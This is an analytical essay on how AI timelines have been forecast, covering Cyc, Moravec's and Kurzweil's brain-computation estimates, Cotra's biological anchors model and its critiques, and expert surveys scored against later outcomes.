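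Cyc's defenders can point to paying customers. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that asked for its help. Doctors at the clinic typed requests in ordinary English, and Cyc found patients for medical studies and gave the reasons for each match. Cyc also used common sense to flag a possible case of insider trading, because an organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years before, and people who sit next to each other usually know each other. Liu, however, argues that the known commercial uses were much the same as services from Oracle or IBM, with no sign that Cyc's supposed intelligence gave it an advantage.

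In an obituary for Lenat, Marcus called Cyc "neither a success nor a failure" and noted that very few AI companies have stayed in business for nearly forty years. He also quoted Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, who said that Cyc remained unmatched in the range of human thoughts it could express and that his group had used its representations for decades. That seems a fair judgement of the research, but the forecast that Cyc would come to learn mainly by reading, rather than from knowledge typed in by people, was wrong.

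### Common sense from text

In 1995 Lenat gave several examples of sentences he thought statistics could not handle. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but it means the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". Another sentence described pouring water into a kettle and then, after the kettle whistles, into a teacup. Japanese has different words for cold and hot water, so a translator has to know that the water in a whistling kettle is hot.

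Pairs like the one about the police became a standard test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. In 2023 Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Marcus, reported that language models had scored above 90% on it by 2019, though the researchers doubted that this proved the models had common sense. Current models handle both of Lenat's examples easily and can explain their answers, although nobody gave them a list of the relevant facts.

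Lenat was right that textbooks and encyclopedias don't state such facts. But when people write about everyday life, their characters wake up before eating breakfast and boil the kettle before pouring the tea. A model trained to predict enormous amounts of such text learns these patterns, including many exceptions, without anyone having to define a separate context for ghost stories.

Lenat ended his 1995 article by asking whether Cyc was necessary, and said that experience would settle the question. Thirty years later, *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* treats it as still open. For most of the uses Lenat intended, though, it is close to settled. He expected Cyc to improve translation and speech recognition, and to help word processors detect that "sock" should be "dock" in a sentence about someone resting his toes on a "wooden sock". Computers now do all of these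 things without Cyc.

There is a better case for Cyc as a check on other systems. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) argued that machine learning finds correlations instead of causes and can't explain its results. Lenat and Marcus made a related argument in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, published a month before Lenat's death. They proposed that a system like Cyc could catch a language model's false statements and show the reasoning behind an answer line by line, while the model suggested new assertions for Cyc. The language model would then supply knowledge that Lenat had once expected Cyc to acquire by reading.

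Lenat thought people had to type in the first million facts, because a program can't understand text without common sense and can't get common sense from text it doesn't understand. Language models start with neither common sense nor an understanding of text, and they acquire both gradually from the same text, since even a poor grasp of one sentence helps a little with predicting the next.

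## Forecasts anchored to the brain's computing power

The builders of Cyc had to decide what common sense consists of. Other forecasters tried to avoid such questions by comparing computers with brains. They estimated how much computation a human brain does, looked up how fast computers were improving, and worked out when computers would match the brain. This is decomposition by factor, with the brain's computation as the anchor, the quantity that stands in for what general AI will require.

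### Moravec and Kurzweil

In 1998, Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, because researchers knew roughly what the retina computes. It detects edges and movements about ten million times a second, and a robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes about a billion instructions a second. A brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions a second. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had used 10^13, and he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

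The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted the connections between nerve cells instead. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion cells by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16

Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to manage this by about 2020.

Moravec and Kurzweil also gave dates for general AI, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists in a short history of the method. Moravec predicted in 1988 that general AI would arrive in 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. Kurzweil settled on the late 2020s in about 2000, as did Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

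| Forecast | What would happen | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations a second for $10 million | 2010 | On time |
| | The same for $1,000 | 2030 | About 13 years early |
| | General AI | 2010 | Not done by then |
| Moravec, 1999 | General AI | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 operations a second for $1,000 | About 2020 | Short by a factor of 100 to 500 |
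| Kurzweil, about 2000 | General AI | Late 2020s | Not yet due |

Moravec's hardware forecast was very good. In 2008 an IBM supercomputer that cost a little over $100 million ran at 10^15 operations a second, so $10 million bought about ten times his target of 10^13. A $700 graphics card passed that target in 2017. Kurzweil missed mainly because his target was 2,000 times higher than Moravec's, and a gap that large shows how little anyone knew about the brain's computing power.

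General AI did not arrive with the hardware, because a computer fast enough to run a mind still needs the mind. The blogger Scott Alexander's 2022 review of this kind of forecast, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, notes that Moravec ignored the cost of training. Training the language model GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 operations. On Moravec's 1988 brain-equivalent computer that would have taken

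3 × 10^23 ÷ 10^13 = 3 × 10^10 seconds

or about 950 years. Kurzweil did say where the software would come from, which was mostly from scanning brains and copying their methods. His date now looks plausible, but AI has got this far without anyone reverse-engineering a brain.

### What Cotra set out to forecast

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, centred the calculation on training. Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. By this definition, if people used the software wherever it was profitable, the world economy would grow about ten times faster, at 20–30% a year.

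Cotra's report forecasts transformative AI, which is not quite general AI. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described a single trained model like GPT-3, copied and used everywhere, that was "not necessarily full blown AGI". But a model that made the economy grow by a quarter every year would have to do a very large share of human work, so her report can fairly be treated as a forecast of something close to general AI.

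Cotra's method treats computation as the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that this replaces a vague question about when AI will be transformative with a concrete one about computation. Cotra first estimated how many FLOP (single additions or multiplications) it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and then asked when anyone could afford them.

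### The six anchors

For most of the anchors, Cotra used a formula that comes down to this:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

She estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because engineers' designs would be less efficient than evolution's. A model of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and bigger models need more training examples.

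The seconds per example were Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She called this quantity the *effective horizon length*. It is roughly how long a model has to act before it gets useful feedback. Someone learning to type finds out about a mistake within a second, while someone learning to run a company may wait years. Cotra thought that anything from a second to several years was plausible, so she split the range into three anchors. With a horizon of about nine hours (32,000 seconds) and 10^14 examples, the formula gives

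10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^34

which is her middle estimate for the medium horizon.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a person's growing up, with a large allowance for inefficiency | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback after about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and gets feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
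| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all nervous systems since the first | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes more than evolution did | No estimate | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs in a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI systems learn much more slowly than people. GPT-3 was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. She then excluded the lowest amounts of computation, arguing that some company would already have built transformative AI if so little were enough. That raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

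For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as clever as a nematode, a tiny worm. With 10^21 animals alive at any time, each doing 10^4 FLOP a second for 10^16 seconds, the total is

10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41

Alexander later gave this figure as 10^45, which is 10,000 times too high. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, warned that Cotra's own figure could be off by many orders of magnitude, which makes it a weak upper bound. Her sum covers only nervous systems, for instance, but rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment.

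Cotra tested the genome anchor on a mouse, whose genome is about as long as a human's. If the genome sets the number of parameters, training a mouse-sized model to learn new video games as people do should have cost about $2.25 million in 2020. Several companies could easily have paid for that, but nobody had such a model, so she gave the genome anchor a weight of only 10%.

The anchors below the medium horizon have a combined weight of 35%, and so do the possibilities above it. The median is therefore close to the medium-horizon estimate, and removing all the other anchors hardly changes the date.

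Weighting the anchors treats them as rival estimates of one quantity, the minimum computation needed for general AI. A comment on *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a review of Cotra's report, points out that the anchors should be combined differently if they are interpreted another way. For example, if AI had to satisfy every anchor, the forecaster should take the largest number instead of an average. Cotra's interpretation is the sensible one, since nobody thinks an AI has to match both a human childhood and all of evolution.

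### From computation to a date

Three more factors turn the requirement into a date. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out Cotra's assumptions next to those of other forecasters:

- *Price.* The cost of a given amount of computation halves every 2.5 years.
- *Spending.* The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. This then doubles about every 2.5 years, until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output.
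- *Algorithms.* Better methods halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, or by about 30% more efficiency a year.

It is possible to reproduce the result roughly by hand. A dollar in 2025 was supposed to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26. Five years of better algorithms would have cut the medium-horizon requirement from 3 × 10^34 to 8 × 10^33. That leaves a gap of about 20 million times. Price and spending each contribute growth of 1.32 times a year, and algorithms 1.3 times, so effective compute grows by

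1.32 × 1.32 × 1.3 ≈ 2.3

times a year. At that rate it takes just under 21 years to close the gap, which gives a date of about 2046. Cotra's full calculation, with every anchor included, had a median of about 2050.

Cotra also described how people might train useful models before then. For customer service, she suggested training a language model on text from the internet, fine-tuning it on transcripts of calls, and improving it with ratings from people. For programming, she suggested rewarding the model when its code ran and passed tests. She wrote this in July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and AI companies later used both methods.

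### How the factors turned out

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander concluded that the forecast's premises were impressively accurate but its date was about twenty years too late. His judgment of the date is unconfirmed, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. He was comparing Cotra's date with current forecasts, which he put between the late 2020s and the 2040s. If those forecasts turn out to be too early, Cotra's will look better. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

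The factors are easier to score because six years of evidence is now available for most of them. Alexander relied on *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 report card by John Crox that uses measurements from the research group Epoch AI.

| Factor | Cotra's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation | 32% more per dollar each year | 35–60% more per dollar each year |
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | About $400 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 |
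| Length of training runs | Left out | Grew |
| Efficiency of algorithms | About 30% better each year | About 200% better each year |
| Computation required | 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP | Still unknown |

Cotra's spending forecast looks even better when compared with those of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. In the summer of 2022, their median forecast was that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million in 2024. OpenAI probably spent about $50 million training GPT-4 in 2022. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a date of about 2090 for transformative AI.

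Cotra expected spending to grow much more slowly after 2025, by about a third each year. So far it hasn't slowed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Those totals include the cost of running models for customers, so they overstate the growth in training spending, but both rates are far above Cotra's forecast.

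The worst error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained a series of image-recognition networks to see how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, an improvement of about 70% a year over seven years. Cotra lowered this rate to about 30%, arguing that researchers make faster progress on a narrow benchmark they can aim at directly than on a broad ability. According to Alexander, later research found nearly the opposite, that efficiency improves fastest on hard, new tasks because researchers have already found the big savings on easy ones.

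One unrepresentative study only partly explains the error. If Cotra had used the study's figure unadjusted, she would have closed about a third of the gap between 30% and 200% on a logarithmic scale. She had also warned readers that she had spent less time on this factor than on any other.

Small differences in yearly growth have a large effect over decades. From GPT-3 to the middle of Cotra's anchors is about twelve orders of magnitude. Alexander puts the growth in effective compute that Cotra expected at 3.6 times a year, and the actual growth at 10.7 times:

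12 ÷ log10(3.6) ≈ 22 years

12 ÷ log10(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, the first rate gives 2042 and the second 2032. The first rate, 3.6 times a year, may be a slip, since Alexander uses the same number for the observed growth in computation alone, excluding improvements in algorithms. Crox gives 2.5 times a year for the original version of a later model in the same family, and about 12 times a year for the actual growth. Those rates give 30 years and 11 years. Thirty years from 2020 is 2050, which is much closer to Cotra's median than 2042 is.

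### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson published the later model in 2023. He kept Cotra's basic method and added a feedback loop, in which progress speeds up as AI systems do more AI research and attract more investment. Davidson guessed that going from AI that could do 1% of tasks to AI that could do 20% would take a hundredfold increase in effective compute, and that going from there to all tasks would take another factor of 10,000. The model gave a date of about 2040 for AI that could do every task people were paid to do in 2020.

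Alexander writes that putting Epoch AI's growth rates into this model moves the date to 2030. But Crox made two changes, and faster growth was the less important one.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement for full automation | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The "about 2030" in Crox's summary is an average over several scenarios. Crox lowered the compute required for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, based on what AI could already do. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, represented about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute and could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's curve implied the lower requirement from those estimates.

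Crox admits that the starting value of 2.5% is hard to ground in evidence. It matters a lot, because a cautious scenario that starts from 1%, with slower growth and a longer tail of difficult tasks, doesn't reach full automation until about 2035. An aggressive scenario that starts from 10% had AI doing all tasks by the end of 2026, which has not happened. However, AI systems now do most of the work behind some new results in mathematics, which Crox had described as a sign of the aggressive scenario.

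Crox's result supports the biological anchors less than Alexander suggests, because the date moved to around 2030 only after Crox replaced the original requirement with one based mostly on the performance of existing AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, had made a similar point about Cotra's report. He got a median of about 2030 by changing only one of her inputs, the computation required.

### Whether the anchors say anything about AI

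Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is no guide to the amount an AI system needs. An engineer in 1890 could not have worked out how powerful an aircraft engine had to be from how much a pigeon eats. Yudkowsky also expected people to discover new methods well before 2050, which could make the computing requirement for older methods irrelevant.

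Cotra's defenders could reply that she had allowed for better algorithms, and that her method would have given a date of about 2050 even if it had been used years earlier. Yudkowsky was unimpressed, and in Alexander's summary of the dispute he predicts that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts general AI 30 years away.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism targeted assumptions the report didn't make about how people would build transformative AI. In the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. A forecaster can doubt every anchor and still think it likely that AI will need more computation than a human brain performs during childhood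 and less than was performed over the whole of evolution.

That is a better use of the anchors, but Cotra's limits were too narrow at the early end. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the middle of today's forecasts.

Current forecasts suggest that Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, but it is hard to say who won the larger argument. Yudkowsky gave no median that could be scored, and AI has improved mostly as Cotra expected, through more computation and steadily better training. In December 2022 Yudkowsky guessed that scaling up ChatGPT would not be enough for general AI and that general AI would take "surprisingly long from here".

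Alexander finds only one break in the trend since 2020. Around 2024, companies began training models to reason at length before answering, which used more computation per question. Alexander thinks this was too small a change to be the kind of new method Yudkowsky had in mind. A reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong argues that it was that kind. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before, yet progress sped up. A defender of Cotra answered in the discussion that longer reasoning gives a one-off gain, because it soon costs more than hiring a person. Both could be right, since a one-off gain worth two years of progress would still make Cotra's date two years too late.

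The anchors are slowly becoming testable. Crox puts effective compute in late 2024 at about 10^28 FLOP, measured against 2020 algorithms, which is the median of the lifetime anchor. AI at the time was useful but far from transformative, so that anchor has probably lost some of its already small weight. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would reach the short-horizon median in late 2027, the medium-horizon one in 2031 and the long-horizon one in 2034. Growth could well slow before then, because Crox expects money to become a constraint around 2030.

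Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has already been ruled out, because the evaluation group METR has found that AI can do tasks that take people hours. He seems to confuse the length of a task with the length of a training example. The short-horizon anchor assumes that a model trained mainly on quick feedback, such as predicting the next word, will transfer what it learns to longer tasks. Language models trained mostly this way can do tasks that take people hours, which is evidence for the anchor.

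### Which numbers carried the result

A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, complained that Cotra's elaborate model added little to one assumption, that computation would keep getting cheaper. If it does so for long enough, there will be enough computation for anything, even a rerun of evolution. In the passage that Alexander quotes, nostalgebraist adds that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. Cotra had been open about where she spent her time, but nostalgebraist objected "that she spent time on the wrong things".

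This criticism by nostalgebraist has aged well, although it emphasised the wrong number. The price of computation changed much as Cotra expected. The largest error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress, which Cotra's report covers in a few paragraphs, compared with many pages on horizon lengths and genomes.

Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident. Cotra gave a wide range for the computation required but used single values for how fast prices fell and algorithms improved. If she had allowed for algorithmic progress of between 30% and 200% a year, with everything else in Alexander's example unchanged, crossing twelve orders of magnitude would take between 13 and 22 years. A forecaster who had seen how much this one factor changed the result would have known where to do more research.

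In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Hobbhahn also estimated that transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040, which is close to what many forecasters think now. He changed the inputs to Cotra's model and allowed for things it left out, such as wars and pandemics. He had two more years of data than she did, but his estimate suggests that the framework could give a reasonable answer when used carefully.

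### Multiplying rough estimates

Alexander takes the episode as encouraging news about forecasting, because fixing one or two numbers would have made Cotra's forecast look prescient. The LessWrong reply disagrees, and uses an example to show when multiplying guesses works. How many car dealerships are there in the United States? Say that 300 million people each buy a car every five years, that each purchase takes two hours of a salesperson's time, that a salesperson spends 2,000 hours a year selling, and that a dealership has ten of them:

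300 million ÷ 5 × 2 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 10 = 6,000

The real number is about 60,000. The estimate was wrong on two inputs. A purchase takes more like five hours, and a dealership has about four salespeople. Correcting both gives 37,500.

Guesses like these work because each is probably off by only a small factor, and some of the errors cancel. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of a little under five. But if one guess has no connection with reality, the product doesn't either, however good the others are. The reply counts the anchors among such guesses and treats the nematodes as a warning sign. It also rejects the defence that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, because absurd answers at both ends are a reason to distrust the method's answer in the middle.

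The objection is strong against Cotra's figure for the computation required, but weaker against her date. Effective compute grows exponentially, so an anchor that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only about five years if growth is 3.6 times a year, and by about three if it is 10.7 times. A poorly grounded anchor can therefore still give a usable date. But Alexander goes too far when he says that the choice of anchor hardly matters. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which moves the date by nearly 13 years at the slower growth rate.

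Errors in the growth rates cancel only if they point in different directions, as MacGregor and Armstrong warned about decomposition in general. Cotra's errors mostly made transformative AI look further away than it does now. She greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, didn't account for training runs getting longer, and expected spending to slow down after 2025. Only her estimate of the cost of a training run in 2025, which was slightly too high, made transformative AI look closer.

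## Expert surveys and collections of published predictions

The forecasts by Simon, Minsky, Moravec and Kurzweil are famous partly because they were bold. Most early papers on AI gave no date for general AI, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason than optimists to write one down. A history built from famous forecasts may therefore make forecasters look more optimistic than they were. Researchers have tried to correct for this by collecting every prediction they could find and by surveying people who work on AI. In some surveys, they also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, which shows whether people who expect AI to do those tasks soon also expect general AI soon.

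### Ninety-five dates

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper draws on the largest collection. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if a source gave a range and the median answer if it reported several experts' answers. If someone had predicted only superintelligent AI, or AI slightly below human level, he used that date unchanged.

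Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. This fits the old suspicion that forecasters always predict AI in about twenty years, because that is soon enough to make their work important but too late for anyone to check during their careers. The predictions gave little support to another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could test fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

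Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and they had clustered around roughly the same number of years until AI as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions probably had the same faults. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because only predictions with short horizons could have failed by then; a 1970 prediction that AI was sixty years away could not have failed by 2012. A 2010 prediction that AI was 16 to 25 years away falls due between 2026 and 2035, so the most recent part of the cluster is only now becoming testable and may well prove correct.

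The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and one of its eight possible entries was "expert authority", which seems to have meant either an expert's unexplained intuition or a layperson's reliance on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had this entry, the same number that the paper had called expert. I. J. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the dubious Minsky quotation in *Life*, was counted as an expert.

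Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what the forecasters did, in a breakdown that Grace published with the correction:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

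People trying to build general AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years, though the groups are small. This may be because they know more about it, or because people who think it is a century away are unlikely to choose to work on it.

### Whose predictions people collect

Muehlhauser examined a related collection of 65 forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, and 18 were by futurists who knew one another from mailing lists in the 1990s. Another 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012 with a mixed group that included a prize-winning mathematician and a historian.

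The people who searched for the predictions worked for MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. One of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was among the futurists, and its website LessWrong had published most of Kruel's interviews. Contractors with friends in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts. The cluster at twenty years could therefore reflect a habit of a few social circles.

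The 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is a better guide to what the field thought than published predictions are, since it also reached people who had never published a forecast. Of those surveyed, 27% expected machines of adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. No such machine existed by 1992, and there was no agreement that one existed by 2022, so only the last group can still be right. Even at the end of the period that Muehlhauser considers the peak of AI hype, only about a quarter of respondents expected success within two decades. Nobody asked respondents how confident they were, and Muehlhauser knows of no other survey on the question until 2005.

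Surveys can also have selection problems. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, examined who answered an often-cited survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom from 2012 and 2013. Of its 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on general AI, and only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in the field. The conference attendees were also the most likely to reply. Armstrong's breakdown suggests that their large share of the sample would have made the predicted dates earlier.

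### Asking everyone who published

Katja Grace, who found the spreadsheet error, has led a series of surveys designed to avoid this problem. Her team at AI Impacts, a research group, writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences. The invitations say little about the topic. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that 352 of 1,634 researchers (21%) responded in 2016. The second survey, in 2022, had about 740 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covered the third, which 2,778 people answered in autumn 2023, most of them for a $50 reward. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, that was 15% of those invited. Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

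Each survey asked in two ways when machines would be able to do all human work. Most respondents gave dates for *high-level machine intelligence*, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group, chosen at random, gave dates for the *full automation of labor*, the point when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both are higher bars than general AI because they include physical work and require machines to be cheaper as well as better.

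| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks: 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks: 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations: 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations: 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| People asked about tasks | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| People asked about occupations | 97 | 202 | 774 |

Forecast dates seem to have depended little on how demanding the target was. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report a 2019 survey that asked machine-learning researchers about a much easier target, machines that beat the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2060, almost the same date as the 2016 and 2022 surveys found for all tasks.

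In the 2016 survey, seniority and citations didn't predict people's answers, but geography did. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do all tasks in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. If expertise were driving the forecasts, seniority and citations should have predicted them better than geography did.

### Tasks and occupations

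Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in the 2016 survey, the 50% date for occupations was 77 years later than the date for tasks. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. Grace and colleagues call this surprising and say they don't know the cause, but they suggest several possible explanations.

One possible explanation for the seventy-year gap is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents would have to think a disruption very likely for this to account for the whole gap.

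Another possibility is that respondents read the occupations question as asking when employers would replace their staff, even though it said "Think feasibility, not adoption". There is some indirect evidence for this in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, which describes the occupations estimate as requiring "economic deployment". If professional reviewers can misread the question, so can people answering a survey in fifteen minutes.

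When asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers) or in science (77), followed by healthcare, management and the arts. These answers are evidence against the further possibility that respondents pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks.

The most likely main cause of the gap is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This led them to decompose the problem before answering it. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will base the date for all occupations on that job, whereas "every task" doesn't bring a particular task to mind. In 1957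 Simon listed what programs could already do and concluded that the rest would follow soon, while Grace's respondents thought of the hardest remaining job and concluded that full automation was a century away. A list of parts can make a forecast earlier or later, depending on which parts it brings to mind. Asking some respondents about all occupations without the preliminary questions would show how much of the gap comes from this effect.

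In the essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander gives a simpler explanation, that most respondents had no settled view and made one up on the spot. He compares them to the public in a 2010 poll, in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than that of "homosexuals". Other results from the surveys support him. In 2023, respondents asked to name the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing all tasks put it 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that turning such answers into a single curve takes several judgement calls. Still, changing how the probabilities were asked for changed the wait by a factor of two, while asking about occupations instead of tasks changed it by a factor of nearly four (93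 years against 24). Vague opinions explain why the wording affected respondents' answers, but not why asking about occupations had such a large effect.

Skilled forecasters show a similar gap. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn a difficult Atari game quickly. In a survey afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance that AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply by 2070. These answers are compatible if the four tests are poor proxies for human work, which is reasonable to believe. However, 38% of the superforecasters agreed that general AI would arrive within fifty years, while only 26% gave it at least an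 even chance by 2070, which is harder to excuse.

People also seem more cautious about work they know well. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of American adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among staff at Anthropic, an AI company, 91% expect AI to be capable of such a discovery by 2030, and more than half expect it to be able to do that much of their own work.

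### How the milestones turned out

The surveys also asked when AI would reach particular milestones, with 32 in the 2016 survey and 39 in the 2023 survey. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The table gives the year by which respondents thought there was an even chance that each task would be feasible. The dates for the payment website and the unsolved problem come from the 2023 survey, and the rest come from the 2016 survey.

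| Task | Expected | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in Python from a description and examples | 2024 | Early (2021) |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About on time |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Early (2023) |
| Build a website that takes payments, with no human help | 2028 | Early (about 2025) |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Early (2025) |
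| Solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics | 2050 | Early (2026) |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the best-seller list | 2049 | Not yet due |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Late |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robots | 2024 | Late |

AI achieved the tasks involving language, code and mathematics on time or early, but was late on the two that require physical manipulation. The forecasts for mathematics had the largest errors. In November 2025 a Chinese model, DeepSeekMath-V2, scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam exam, on which the best student had scored 90. Respondents in 2016 had expected that to take about 34 years. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem for which nobody could predict the date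 of a solution, because solving it would take insight and not just hard work. They thought its age hinted that a proof was probably not close, but it was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI.

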